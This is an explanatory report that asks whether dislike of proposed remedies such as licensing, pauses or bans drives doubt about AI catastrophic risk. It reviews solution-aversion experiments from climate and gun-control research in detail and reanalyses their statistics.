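# Does dislike of proposed remedies drive denial of AI catastrophic risk?

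## What does the claim say, and what else could explain the same pattern?

Solution aversion is the tendency to judge a problem less real or less serious because one dislikes the proposed remedy. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) introduced the term in social psychology to explain part of the gap between American conservatives and liberals over climate science. The same explanation could apply to warnings about artificial intelligence. People who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe usually propose remedies such as testing rules, licences, a pause or a ban, and some of those who reject the warning may be reacting to the remedy.

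Suppose someone says, "AI will not kill us, and this is an excuse for regulation." The quotation is invented, but several writers made similar statements in September 2026. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over what he saw as a danger to humankind, and a loud public argument followed. In the conservative magazine *The New American*, Dragu (2026) asked in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* whether the warnings were "an excuse for global control". The essayist Michael Lind wrote in the subtitle of *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) that "rushed regulation is bad regulation".

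The invented sentence joins a belief about a danger to a complaint about a policy, but it does not show why the speaker holds both views. Perhaps the speaker disliked regulation first and found the danger hard to believe as a result. Perhaps the speaker looked at the technology, concluded that it could not do what people fear, and then wondered why anyone wanted to regulate it. Or perhaps the speaker picked up both views from a favourite politician.

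### The danger and the remedies

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Someone who says only that AI will not kill us has not addressed the loss of control. In 2024, Grace and colleagues asked 1,580 AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Over half put the chance at 10% or more, according to the blogger Scott Alexander (*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 2026).

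A remedy is a policy that people propose against the danger. From mild to drastic, the main ones are:

- Voluntary testing: developers check their own systems for dangerous abilities, and no law compels them to.
- Audits: outsiders inspect a developer's systems and safety practices and report what they find.
- Liability: courts make developers pay for harm after it has happened.
- Licensing: developers need a regulator's approval before they train or release certain systems.
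- Limits on computing power: governments cap the chips or the amount of calculation that may go into one system.
- A pause: developers stop building more capable systems for a fixed time or until they meet safety conditions.
- An international ban: states agree by treaty that nobody may build certain systems.

The order is rough, since heavy damages could hurt a company more than an easily obtained licence. People who complain about "regulation" rarely object to the whole list. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said of the fears "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Yet he accepts that product liability should discipline the industry and objects to a system of official approval, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Lind would also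 rely on existing law, with modifications, before industry self-regulation or new comprehensive rules. If dislike of licensing drives somebody's doubt, the doubt should ease when liability is the only remedy proposed, so anyone testing for solution aversion has to specify the remedy.

### Aversion, attraction and fear

Troy Campbell, quoted by IFLScience, said of solution aversion, "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." A more familiar explanation is that people look away from a danger because it frightens them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments in the AI risk debate, records this version, in which researchers and institutions slip into denial "because the risks are unsettling". A person with solution aversion is bothered by the proposed remedy, such as a licence, and may not find the danger unsettling at all.

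Solution attraction is the opposite bias, in which people judge a problem more real or more serious because they like the proposed remedy. A person who has wanted for years to break the power of technology companies may find talk of extinction persuasive partly for that reason. That person would be sincere, but would have accepted the warning too easily. Critics usually make a harsher charge, that the people giving the warnings are acting in bad faith. For example, the commentator Mollie Hemingway, whose views LaChance (2026) relays in *Mollie Hemingway*, says that the AI "hysteria" is about regulatory capture and control.

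*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) pairs two biases, defining aversion as "denying" a problem's severity and attraction as "exaggerating" it. Applying either definition requires knowing how severe the problem is. Nobody knows that for AI, so it is safer to say that people rate the risk as "less" or "more" severe.

### Four opinions that pass for denial

The plainest form of denial is to say that the danger does not exist. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who now runs AMI Labs, comes close to this when he says he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

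Others hold that the danger exists but is improbable. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) includes an argument from Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, that every doomsday scenario needs a long chain of conditions and fails if any one of them is not met. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of all five is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. At 90% each, it is 59%, so the result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step.

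A person can also expect powerful AI and think the outcome would be mild. One of the common objections Yampolskiy lists is that superintelligence "would (probably) not be catastrophic".

Finally, a person can accept that the danger is real but say that it is not a priority. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that this comparison may have put some people off, and notes that people who reject part of the statement might still support action to reduce the risk.

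Surveys can find ideological differences on one of these opinions but not another. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems*, found large ideological differences among Americans over how severe problems are for society and how much priority government should give them, but none over how bad a problem is for an individual who has it. They did not find this pattern in the United Kingdom. Kafka and colleagues measured issue salience, which is how important or urgent a person thinks a problem is. Their results are therefore more direct evidence about the priority people give a problem than about whether they believe it is real.

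The word "denial" also implies that the risk is real. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus, so the definition applies only if such a consensus exists. Even he thinks "skepticism" is a fairer label for views about future superintelligent systems, where the evidence is weaker. The rest of this report mostly uses "doubt" and "disbelief" instead, because they describe the same state of mind without calling it a mistake.

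### Six explanations for one pattern

Suppose a survey finds that people who dislike licensing also tend to doubt the danger. At least six explanations fit this pattern, and more than one may apply to the same person.

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, often without noticing. In solution aversion, as Campbell and Kay meant it, people who dislike a remedy wish the danger were unreal, so they scrutinize alarming evidence more harshly and come to doubt it. Campbell told Physics Today, in *Journalists examine the solution aversion response to climate science*, that the term "puts a label and framework around a concept" that theories of motivated reasoning had already suggested. The dislike can be financial, since, as Yampolskiy points out, many AI researchers and executives have careers and stock options that a moratorium would threaten. A telltale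 sign of solution aversion would be that people find more fault with the same safety study when a disliked remedy follows it, even if the remedy comes from someone who had no part in the study.

Expressive responding means giving a survey answer to signal a loyalty or a policy view rather than to report a belief. Someone who opposes licensing AI might say there is no danger of extinction to register that opposition, while their belief about the danger stays the same. If that is what happens, reported doubt should fall when the survey lets people record their view of licensing first, because they no longer need to express it through the question about risk. Motivated reasoning gives no reason to expect such a fall. Survey researchers often test for expressive responding by paying people for correct answers, but nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction. Expressive responding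 should not be the default explanation in any case. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), a review of work on American politics, found the evidence for insincere answers limited and ambiguous.

A party cue is a signal of where one's political side stands, which people may adopt without weighing the evidence. Such cues could produce both doubt about the risk and dislike of the remedy. Doubt should then be strongest among partisans who follow political news closely, and it should shift when leaders change their position even if the remedy stays the same. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that news reception was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that cues from opponents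 also matter, with signals from Democratic leaders setting off a backlash among Republicans. On AI, the signals in September 2026 were mixed. LaChance wrote of Democrats "inciting panic", while Lind observed that Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had both supported enforcing existing laws.

Listeners may also discount a warning, and so come to doubt the risk, because the speaker would gain from the remedy. Alexander lists the motives that critics impute to AI companies: making the product sound powerful, distracting the public from present harms, and regulatory capture, which means winning rules that shut out competitors. He rejects all of them, but some listeners accept at least one, which gives them a reason for doubt unrelated to any dislike of rules. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the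 AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies flood the debate with future risks, in contrast to the cigarette makers who sowed doubt to ward off regulation. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the press coverage a misdirection and complains that public-interest regulators no longer function. Solution aversion is a poor explanation for Bode's view, since he wants more from regulators.

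On this account, people should be less doubtful when the same warning and remedy come from someone who stands to lose by them. Coxon seems to be such a person, since Alexander estimates that Coxon gave up millions of dollars in equity. However, Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", and anyone who believes that can keep discounting the warning. Whether such discounting is sound reasoning is a separate question.

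Reverse causation means that people oppose a remedy because they already doubt the danger, and so see drawbacks but no benefit. LeCun may be an example. In Seoul in October 2026, he gave technical reasons for opposing calls to slow AI development, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* for the Korean outlet iNews24. He said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that progress comes gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. But he may not have formed his views in the order he presented them. If doubt does come first, new evidence about the danger should change people's view of the policy, while a new remedy should not change their view of the danger.

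The remaining possibility is that a third factor, such as ideology or distrust, causes both doubt about the risk and dislike of the remedy. Someone who trusts neither scientists nor officials will discount the scientists' warnings and resist the officials' licences. Party cues are one kind of common cause, but they are worth treating separately because researchers can observe what leaders say. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) links support for regulation to trust, perceived risk and the credibility of institutions. A common cause would produce this pattern, but the pattern also fits several of the other explanations. If distrust is the common cause, the link between doubt and dislike should disappear among people with the same level of distrust, and persuading one of them that the danger is real should not make the licence more welcome.

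People who believe AI is dangerous need the same scrutiny. Someone who fears AI and wants a ban may want it because of the fear, or may have disliked the companies first and accepted the fear because it suited that dislike. Both kinds of people would give the same answers in a survey.

### Why a correlation cannot choose, and what random assignment adds

A common cause can produce a strong association by itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose that among 100 distrustful people, 80% oppose licensing and 80% doubt the danger, while among 100 trusting people, 20% oppose licensing and 20% doubt the danger. Within each group, the two attitudes are unrelated. When the groups are combined, the 100 opponents of licensing consist of 80 distrustful and 20 trusting people, of whom 64 + 4 = 68 doubt the danger. Among the 100 supporters, 16 + 16 = 32 do. Opponents of licensing are therefore more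 than twice as likely as supporters to doubt the danger, although neither attitude affected the other. Analysts can adjust for distrust if it was measured well, but they still can't tell from the adjusted figures whether dislike of licensing led to doubt or the reverse.

A framing experiment gives random groups different presentations of an issue and compares their answers. For example, two groups could read the same description of the danger, followed by a licensing scheme for one group and a liability rule for the other. Because assignment is random, the groups match on average in ideology, distrust and earlier beliefs. If the licensing group then reports more doubt, by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the text. Reverse causation and common causes cannot explain it.

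An experiment that varies the proposed remedy can still leave other explanations open. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that common experimental designs change other things along with motivation. This violates excludability, the condition that the treatment affects the outcome only through the variable under study. Mentioning a licensing scheme may tell readers which party is speaking or hint that a large company stands to gain, and it gives opponents of licensing something to protest against in their next answer. Any of these could raise reported doubt about the risk, even in a reader who weighs the evidence fairly.

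Solution aversion also predicts that the licensing text should raise doubt among people who dislike licensing. If solution attraction operates too, the text should lower doubt among people who like licensing. Such a difference between groups in the size of an effect is called an interaction, and an analyst who looks only at the overall average may miss it because the two changes can cancel out. Kafka and colleagues looked for this pattern in issues on which left and right did not differ beforehand, and in four experiments a gap opened once they paired the issue with a liberal or a conservative solution. An interaction does not by itself show that dislike of licensing causes the added doubt, because people are randomly assigned a text but not an attitude to licensing. People who dislike licensing also differ from the rest in trust, party and knowledge of the subject, and any of those could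 explain why the text leaves them more doubtful.

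## What did the original experiments find?

Campbell and Kay ran one survey of people's existing attitudes and three experiments that varied the remedy people read about. Two of the four studies dealt with climate change, one with air pollution, and the last with violent break-ins, a problem on which they expected liberals to be the doubters.

### A survey on climate and the economy

In Study 1, the researchers asked 189 people whether they agreed with climate science, how likely it was that humans were causing climate change, what the solutions would do to the economy, and how strongly they believed in free markets. NeuroLogica Blog's *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014) quotes the results. Fewer Republicans (60%) than Democrats (81%) agreed with the science. Republicans expected the solutions to hurt the economy a little (an average score of −0.42), while Democrats expected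 them to help a little (0.55). Republicans averaged 82 on belief in free markets, and Democrats averaged 59.

People who expected the solutions to harm the economy also tended to be more sceptical of climate science. Solution aversion predicts this, but the causation could easily run the other way, since a carbon tax looks like pure cost to someone who doubts that the climate is warming.

The averages also limit how much of the party gap economic worry could explain. On whether humans are causing climate change, Republicans averaged 4.83 and Democrats 6.49, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). On the economic effect of the solutions, the gap was only about 0.53 standard deviations. Even if economic expectations perfectly predicted belief in human causation within each party, along a straight line, a gap of 0.53 in expectations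 would produce a gap of only 0.53 in belief, or 44% of the real one. With a correlation of 0.4, which is more realistic for survey answers, the share drops to about 18%.

The parties differ by about 1.05 standard deviations in their belief in free markets, so that belief could account for more. Campbell and Kay claim only that Republican scepticism "may be partly attributable" to a conflict between values and solutions, and "partly" fits these numbers.

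### Forty Republicans and a temperature forecast

Study 2 made the idea well known. Republicans and Democrats read a statement from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then read a speech that paired this figure with green technology and the free market, while others read one that paired it with limits on emissions.

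According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, 55% of Republicans who read about green technology said temperatures would rise by at least the stated amount, compared with 22% of those who read about emission limits. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) reported a wider gap, 64% to 17%, from a separate item that combined beliefs about climate change.

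Large as they look, these percentages describe very few people. Study 2 had 40 Republicans, and the only way to divide 40 people that fits all four percentages is 22 in the green-technology group and 18 in the emission-limits group. The main result then looks like this:

| Republicans who read about | Expected at least 3.2 degrees | Expected less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green technology | 12 (55%) | 10 | 22 |
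| Emission limits | 4 (22%) | 14 | 18 |

If the remedy had made no difference, about nine people in the green-technology group and seven in the emission-limits group would have accepted the forecast. The finding therefore depends on roughly three people in each group.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true gaps that are reasonably compatible with a result like this. The observed gap is 0.545 − 0.222 = 0.323, or 32 percentage points. To find the uncertainty, take each group, multiply the share who accepted the forecast by the share who did not, and divide by the number of people:

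- Green technology: 0.545 × 0.455 / 22 = 0.0113
- Emission limits: 0.222 × 0.778 / 18 = 0.0096

The standard error is the square root of the sum, which is 0.144. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, which gives 32.3 ± 28.3, or about 4 to 61 points. The true effect could be too small to matter or large enough to explain most Republican doubt.

If one person in the green-technology group had given the other answer, the interval would have included zero. The method used to calculate the interval is also only a rough approximation for groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which does not rely on that approximation, gives a p-value of about 0.054, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The evidence is stronger for the combined item, where the counts are 14 of 22 and 3 of 18 and the interval runs from about 21 to 73 points. But the same 40 people answered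 both questions, so if chance had put the more receptive Republicans in the green-technology group, it would have inflated both results.

Small studies also can only detect large effects. With a standard error of 0.144, a gap had to reach about 28 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap were 15 points, every study of this size that found a significant effect in the right direction would report almost double the true gap or more. This is a good reason to treat 32 points as a high estimate until larger studies confirm it. Other researchers have since run some larger studies.

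The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers. This is only weak evidence that disliking a remedy doesn't affect liberals' beliefs, because few Democrats object to green technology. Democrats' agreement with the science may also have been too high to rise much, since four in five already agreed in Study 1.

In the emission-limits group, 78% of Republicans declined to endorse a rise of at least 3.2 degrees, but that does not mean they all denied climate change. Someone who expected a rise of three degrees would be counted with someone who expected none. In the terms used for AI, the question groups people who think the danger does not exist with people who think it will be milder than the warnings suggest.

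### What else differed between the two speeches

The researchers assigned the speeches in Study 2 at random, which rules out the reverse causation that is possible in Study 1. However, nobody read the forecast without a remedy, so we don't know how many Republicans would have accepted it on its own. If the figure is 55%, emission limits reduced acceptance and green technology had no effect, which is pure solution aversion. If it is 22%, green technology raised acceptance and emission limits had no effect, which is pure solution attraction. Any figure in between would mean that both remedies had an effect.

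Study 1 can't supply the missing number because it measured agreement with climate science in general, which is easier to give than endorsement of a specific rise in temperature. Among its Republicans, 60% agreed without being offered a particular policy, which would point to aversion if the two percentages were comparable.

Even results from a group given no remedy would have been hard to interpret. Most Republicans in 2014 had heard for years that climate change called for regulation, and many would have thought of regulation as soon as they read the forecast. If this group had answered like the emission-limits group, its members might have been reacting to a remedy they had thought of themselves. This problem should be smaller for a danger whose remedies the public knows less well.

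The green-technology speech also promised that the nation would profit. The Bangor Daily News describes the contrast as "the prospect of regulation" versus "the prospect of profit". Republicans may have accepted the forecast more readily because the speech promised profit or flattered their country, rather than because the policy left markets alone. Separating these explanations would require at least two more speeches: one promising national profit from emission limits and one recommending green technology without promising profit.

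A speech praising free markets also sounds like a Republican's, and a speech favouring emission limits sounds like a Democrat's. A Republican might trust the forecast more in the free-market speech simply because the speaker seems to be a fellow Republican. This is the excludability problem that Tappin and colleagues raised, and Study 2 does not rule it out.

### Air pollution, among Republicans only

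Study 3 partly controls for party, because all 120 participants were Republicans. They read claims from the American Lung Association about the harm air pollution does to people's health, together with a remedy that either suited free-market views or relied on government regulation. The researchers then compared Republicans who believed strongly in free markets with those who did not.

The prediction here is an interaction, and it can be written as a short equation:

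acceptance = a + b·F + c·M + d·(F × M)

F is the strength of a person's belief in free markets. M is 1 if they read about the market-friendly remedy and 0 if they read about regulation. Switching from regulation to the market-friendly remedy changes acceptance by c + d·F. If d is zero, the switch has the same effect on everyone, perhaps because one text is better written. If d is positive, the switch raises acceptance more among people who believe more strongly in free markets, as solution aversion predicts.

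Campbell and Kay found the predicted interaction. Republicans with strong free-market views were more accepting of the health claims when the remedy suited those views. Campbell made a similar distinction when he told VICE News, "It's about ideology not about party membership." Everyone in Study 3 was a Republican, so party membership alone cannot explain why some reacted more strongly than others.

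Partisan cues could still explain part of the result. Republicans who believe strongly in free markets probably follow conservative politics more closely than other Republicans, so they may be quicker to recognize which side a remedy comes from. They may also trust regulators less. Either difference could produce the same interaction. Still, Study 3 is stronger evidence than Study 2 that the content of the remedy matters, because it links the size of the reaction to the value that the remedy conflicts with.

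### Home intruders and gun control

If solution aversion is a general human tendency, liberals should show it when they dislike the remedy. In Study 4, fewer than 200 people read an article about violent home break-ins that favoured either tighter or looser gun laws, then rated how serious the problem was.

Supporters of gun control rated the seriousness of break-ins at 0.21 on average when the article favoured gun control and −0.55 when it opposed it. The scores seem to combine several questions on a scale where zero is near the average. The difference is almost one standard deviation, which is very large for an experiment where people read a short text. If the scores follow a bell curve, about five in six supporters who read the article favouring gun control rated break-ins as more serious than the average supporter who read the article opposing it.

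Supporters of gun rights scored 0.07 when the article favoured gun control and somewhat higher when it opposed gun control. The difference was in the predicted direction, but the paper's wording, "directionally" lower, is usually used when a difference is too small to rule out chance. The experiment was designed to show liberal bias and did, but it found much less bias among supporters of gun rights.

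The scores also show that a remedy can create a disagreement about facts. The two camps were only 0.14 apart when the article favoured gun control, but more than 0.62 apart when it opposed gun control. Nearly all of the change came from gun-control supporters giving the problem lower ratings.

The weakness of Study 4 is that its articles argued about what causes the violence as well as recommending a policy. A gun-control supporter who finds the explanation plainly wrong has a reason to distrust the rest of the article, including its claims about how bad the violence is. That reader might give the lower score without any wish for the problem to go away. Study 2 has less of this problem because everybody read the same IPCC forecast and only the speech changed.

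### How far the authors went

Campbell and Kay explain their results through people's need for consistency. Someone who accepts that a problem is serious but finds the solution unacceptable faces a dilemma. In a passage quoted on NeuroLogica Blog, they write that people usually "shape their factual beliefs" to fit their moral beliefs, which reduces the dilemma. They also draw on system justification theory, which holds that people tend to defend the social system they live in. A remedy that would change how the economy works threatens that system, and doubting the problem is a way to protect it.

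The experiments show that people's answers change when the remedy changes. That is consistent with this account, but it does not show that people feel the dilemma and then escape it. People who felt no dilemma would give similar answers if they discounted a speaker they found untrustworthy.

Steven Novella, the neurologist who writes NeuroLogica Blog, thought the results matched his own experience and illustrated them with an email from a climate sceptic. The correspondent said that most sceptics accept that the earth is warming, "quibble" over the role of carbon dioxide, and reject the claim that warming is an imminent threat that must be countered, because any action would be useless or harmful. Novella reads this as solution aversion, but it fits poorly because the correspondent's final claim combines danger with policy, and the objection is to the policy. People can openly reject a remedy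 because they think it would not work, and a researcher who counts them as doubting the danger will overestimate solution aversion.

Campbell and Kay made more cautious claims about their findings than some of their readers did. Bangor Daily News called Study 2 "powerful evidence" that hostility to costly regulation motivates many climate sceptics. Campbell and Kay told Duke Today that other factors also influence how people see the policy implications of science, and that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture. In a passage that Physics Today quotes from their paper, they call solution aversion a novel perspective that "complements much previous theory and research". In the abstract, they present it as a source of motivated scepticism but don't claim it is the only one.

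Kay went further in a comment to Duke Today, saying that people are more likely to deny a problem the more its solution threatens them. Study 3 supports this in part, since the people with the strongest free-market views reacted the most. But none of the three experiments offered the same people a mild, a moderate and a drastic version of one policy, so the results don't show whether a licensing scheme for AI would produce less doubt than an international ban.

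The 2014 experiments are also a weak basis for advice about persuasion. Physics Today reported that the journalist Chris Mooney, writing in the Washington Post, found the study useful but warned against assuming that praising green technology as a free-market solution would make climate change less divisive. Participants read one speech and answered immediately, but outside the experiment they would also hear from politicians who oppose the speech and keep hearing about carbon taxes.

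### Neutral issues that became partisan

The American parties had been divided over climate change and gun control long before 2014, so participants came to Studies 2 and 4 with fixed loyalties. AI risk is a newer issue, and the parties were still sending mixed signals on it in September 2026. The experiments Kafka and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2025 are closer to the case of AI risk, because they used issues that did not divide left and right until the researchers attached a partisan solution.

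The results are easier to interpret when both groups start from the same rating. In an invented example, liberals and conservatives both rate a problem 6 out of 10 when no solution is mentioned. With a liberal solution attached, conservatives rate it 5 and liberals rate it 7. Measured from the baseline of 6, the conservatives' one-point drop is solution aversion and the liberals' one-point rise is solution attraction. Study 2 in 2014 could not separate the two. Kafka and colleagues report that both contributed to their results. If the same holds for AI, some of the concern among supporters of a pause would come from liking the pause.

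However, these experiments measured issue salience, whereas Study 2 measured whether people accepted a forecast. A person can give a problem lower priority without changing their belief about how bad it is.

Blumenau and Lauderdale list three things that voters might disagree about when they rank problems: how bad the problem is for the people who have it, how common it is, and whether government action can fix it. A proposed solution is directly relevant to the third. Suppose a conservative reads about a problem together with a liberal programme that she expects to fail. She may reasonably conclude that government can do little about the problem and that others should come first. She then rates it lower, even though she still thinks it is just as severe and common as before.

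The word "salience" adds to the confusion because scholars use it "imprecisely and inconsistently", according to *How Can We Size Your Core Issue?*, which tested measures of salience against bodily responses. Most mean how important an issue is to a person, but some mean how readily the person's attitudes come to mind, and others think it implies strong emotion. *Solution spillover* defines it mainly as importance but also includes concern. Concern is closer to a belief about danger than priority is, so an experiment that reported the two separately would be more useful for the question about AI.

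Study 3 of the 2025 paper examined why the two sides differ and found evidence that zero-sum beliefs play a role. These are beliefs that one party can gain only if the other loses. To someone who thinks this way, admitting that a problem is important helps liberals win if the problem calls for a liberal solution.

This motive differs from the one Campbell described in 2014. A free-market conservative who dislikes a carbon tax because it is a tax should dislike it equally if Republicans propose it, but a conservative with zero-sum beliefs may object mainly to the other side's success and could accept the same tax from a Republican president. Campbell's remark that the effect is about ideology and "not about party membership" fits the air-pollution study better than it fits this result.

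Dislike of the other party may even be enough on its own to divide people on an issue. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs*, a study of responses to the COVID-19 pandemic, found that hostility towards the opposing party politicized seemingly neutral issues but had little effect on issues that were already political. The researchers did not find this effect when they replaced hostility with a measure of how strongly people identified with their own party. Kafka and colleagues also used neutral issues, and a liberal or conservative solution reminds people of the party they dislike. Some of the division they observed could therefore come from that reminder and not from objections to what the solution would do. An experiment could test this by keeping the solution the same and changing only the party that proposes it.

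Kafka and Campbell's public examples have the same ambiguity. Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About* lists three: COVID-19, which became divisive once mask mandates and shutdowns arrived; climate change, which was less controversial before people linked it to sweeping regulation; and childhood obesity, which was hard to oppose as a cause until Michelle Obama championed school lunch reforms. These are illustrations, and the experiments used other issues. In the obesity case, the remedy and its famous Democratic sponsor arrived together, so we can't tell from the history which of them put conservatives off.

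Kafka and Campbell first advise offering several solutions, because people who see only one, and dislike it, can easily reject the whole issue. They also suggest avoiding language that implies one side must lose. The first suggestion follows from either version of the theory, provided that the solutions do not all come from the same party.

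## Has the effect held up in larger climate studies?

No published paper seems to be devoted to repeating Study 2, in which Republicans read one temperature forecast alongside either green technology or emission limits. A repeat would be easy to run, but researchers would need nearly 400 Republicans in each group, where Campbell and Kay had about 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points.

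The next best evidence comes from a few experiments that varied the remedy and then measured what people believed. Other large studies tested climate messages in general or looked for motivated reasoning with a different motive, so they provide less evidence about the effect of remedies.

### The same climate study after two news stories

In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues describe an experiment with about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. They published the study in 2015 as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*. Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the environment to offset warming, for example with machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

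Participants first read one of three news stories. In one, a group of scientists called for a stricter limit on carbon dioxide than the United Nations' target. In another, the same group called for more investment in geoengineering. The control group read about a town that made property developers pay for traffic lights.

Everyone then read the same article, which the researchers had assembled from real papers. It reported that carbon dioxide stays in the air longer than scientists had thought, so planned emission limits would not prevent catastrophe. Participants rated how convincing the study was, whether its authors were biased and whether its computer models were reliable. Harsher ratings from participants shown a remedy they disliked would be a sign of solution aversion.

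Kahan and colleagues grouped people by cultural values instead of party. Hierarchical individualists prize commerce and industry and resist limits on them, while egalitarian communitarians see commerce and industry as sources of unfairness. Hierarchical individualists rated the study 0.17 standard deviations more valid after the geoengineering story than after the emission-limits story. Egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 standard deviations less valid, so the gap between the groups was 0.37 smaller after the geoengineering story.

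The 2014 result can be put on roughly the same scale. If people's readiness to accept a forecast follows a bell curve, a rise from 22% to 55% acceptance is a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations. That is five times the shift among hierarchical individualists. The 95% interval for their shift runs from about 0.01 to 0.33, which is consistent with a very small effect but not with one as large as in 2014. The comparison is loose because rating a study differs from endorsing a forecast.

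The control group also provides a baseline, which Study 2 lacked. Among Americans, the emission-limits story made the two cultural groups disagree more about the study than the control group's traffic-lights story did. After the geoengineering story, they disagreed about as much as in the control group. We would expect this pattern if one side disliked emission limits and the other side liked them.

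Beliefs about climate change itself changed less. On whether the planet is warming, whether humans are responsible and how much harm will follow, the gap between the two cultural groups did not differ significantly from one news story to another. People were apparently quicker to revise their opinion of a study they had just read than a view they had held for years.

The two stories also had different pictures. The emission-limits story showed smokestacks and a group of Indian women under a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, and the geoengineering story showed drawings of futuristic machines. Some readers may have reacted to the environmentalist imagery rather than the policy. Kahan and colleagues chose the images on purpose, because their theory is that people accept or reject evidence according to what it seems to imply about their group's values, which makes a remedy matter as a symbol. Campbell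 and Kay put more weight on the remedy's economic effects, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

In *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, Skuce (2015) objected that the geoengineering story misrepresented expert opinion, and concluded that the experiment had not shown what its authors claimed. The objection is a good reason not to use the story in a real campaign, but it is a weaker criticism of the experiment, since a made-up remedy can still show how people respond to remedies.

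### Free-market solutions and changes of habit

Graham Dixon of Ohio State University ran an experiment closer to the 2014 one, which he described in the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Polarized Opinion on Climate Change and Messages that Move Conservatives* (2017). He said that messages about free-market solutions made conservatives more accepting of climate change, while messages about scientific consensus or religious values did not. No message worked better for everyone, and Dixon warned that a free-market message might backfire among liberals.

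West's *Consensus Messaging vs. Message Targeting in Science Communication* quotes the paper's description of the free-market text, a testimonial from a "Dr. Hoffmann", who favoured a free-market solution and gave the example of energy deregulation increasing the supply of renewable power in Arizona. Dixon and his co-authors drew on speeches that the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe had given to conservative audiences. Conservative readers therefore met both a new remedy and a speaker who sounded like a fellow conservative, which is the same problem that affects Study 2.

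Dixon told the podcast that conservative scepticism is "largely a product of perceived threats" from climate policy. His experiment does not establish this, because a market-friendly message might also reassure people whose doubts began with something a politician said.

Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020), in *Don't Tell Me What to Do*, tested messages proposing different climate remedies on 1,915 people recruited online. Some messages recommended voluntary changes in behaviour and others new laws. Recommending changes in behaviour weakened people's belief that climate change is speeding up. It also lowered their trust in climate scientists, willingness to cut their own emissions and support for candidates who favour climate action. Attributing the messages to a climate scientist, rather than to nobody in particular, made no difference.

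Palm and colleagues found that a remedy reduced belief in one aspect of the danger, in a much larger sample than Campbell and Kay's. But they report this drop for advice about voluntary changes to personal habits. Someone who doubts climate change out of dislike for regulation should mind such advice less than new laws. People apparently have other reasons to dislike a remedy, such as inconvenience or guilt.

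They may also dislike being told what to do. Psychologists call this reactance. People who feel that a message threatens their freedom resist it to get that freedom back. Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks tested for it in *Is it Up to Me or Them?*, in which 623 people read an article about transport that called for either individual changes or new policies. According to Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance*, the participants were in Germany, and they saw the calls for individual change as the greater threat to their autonomy. Those calls also led readers to rate the scientists and activists who made them lower on expertise, integrity and goodwill.

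In both experiments, an unwelcome request somewhat reduced participants' trust in the messenger. Palm's participants may have doubted that climate change was accelerating because they no longer trusted the people saying so. This explanation doesn't assume that they wanted the danger to be unreal.

Popular Science's *Why forcing people to go green can backfire* covers a survey of more than 3,000 Germans, which found that strict measures such as bans on driving in city centres can weaken green values even in people who care about the climate. But the survey concerned values, and someone can care less about the environment while still believing that the planet is warming.

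### Ten messages and 13,544 people

The largest relevant study, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), tested the ten most-cited strategies for communicating about climate change on 13,544 Americans. A megastudy tests many messages at once on one big sample so that researchers can compare them fairly. This one was also a registered report, which means the journal reviewed the plan and agreed in principle to publish the study before seeing the results. *Nature Climate Change* accepted the plan in August 2023. Registered reports make disappointing results less likely to go unpublished, which is a particular risk in a field with many small experiments.

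Before the main study, the team ran five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 people in all. They found only limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone.

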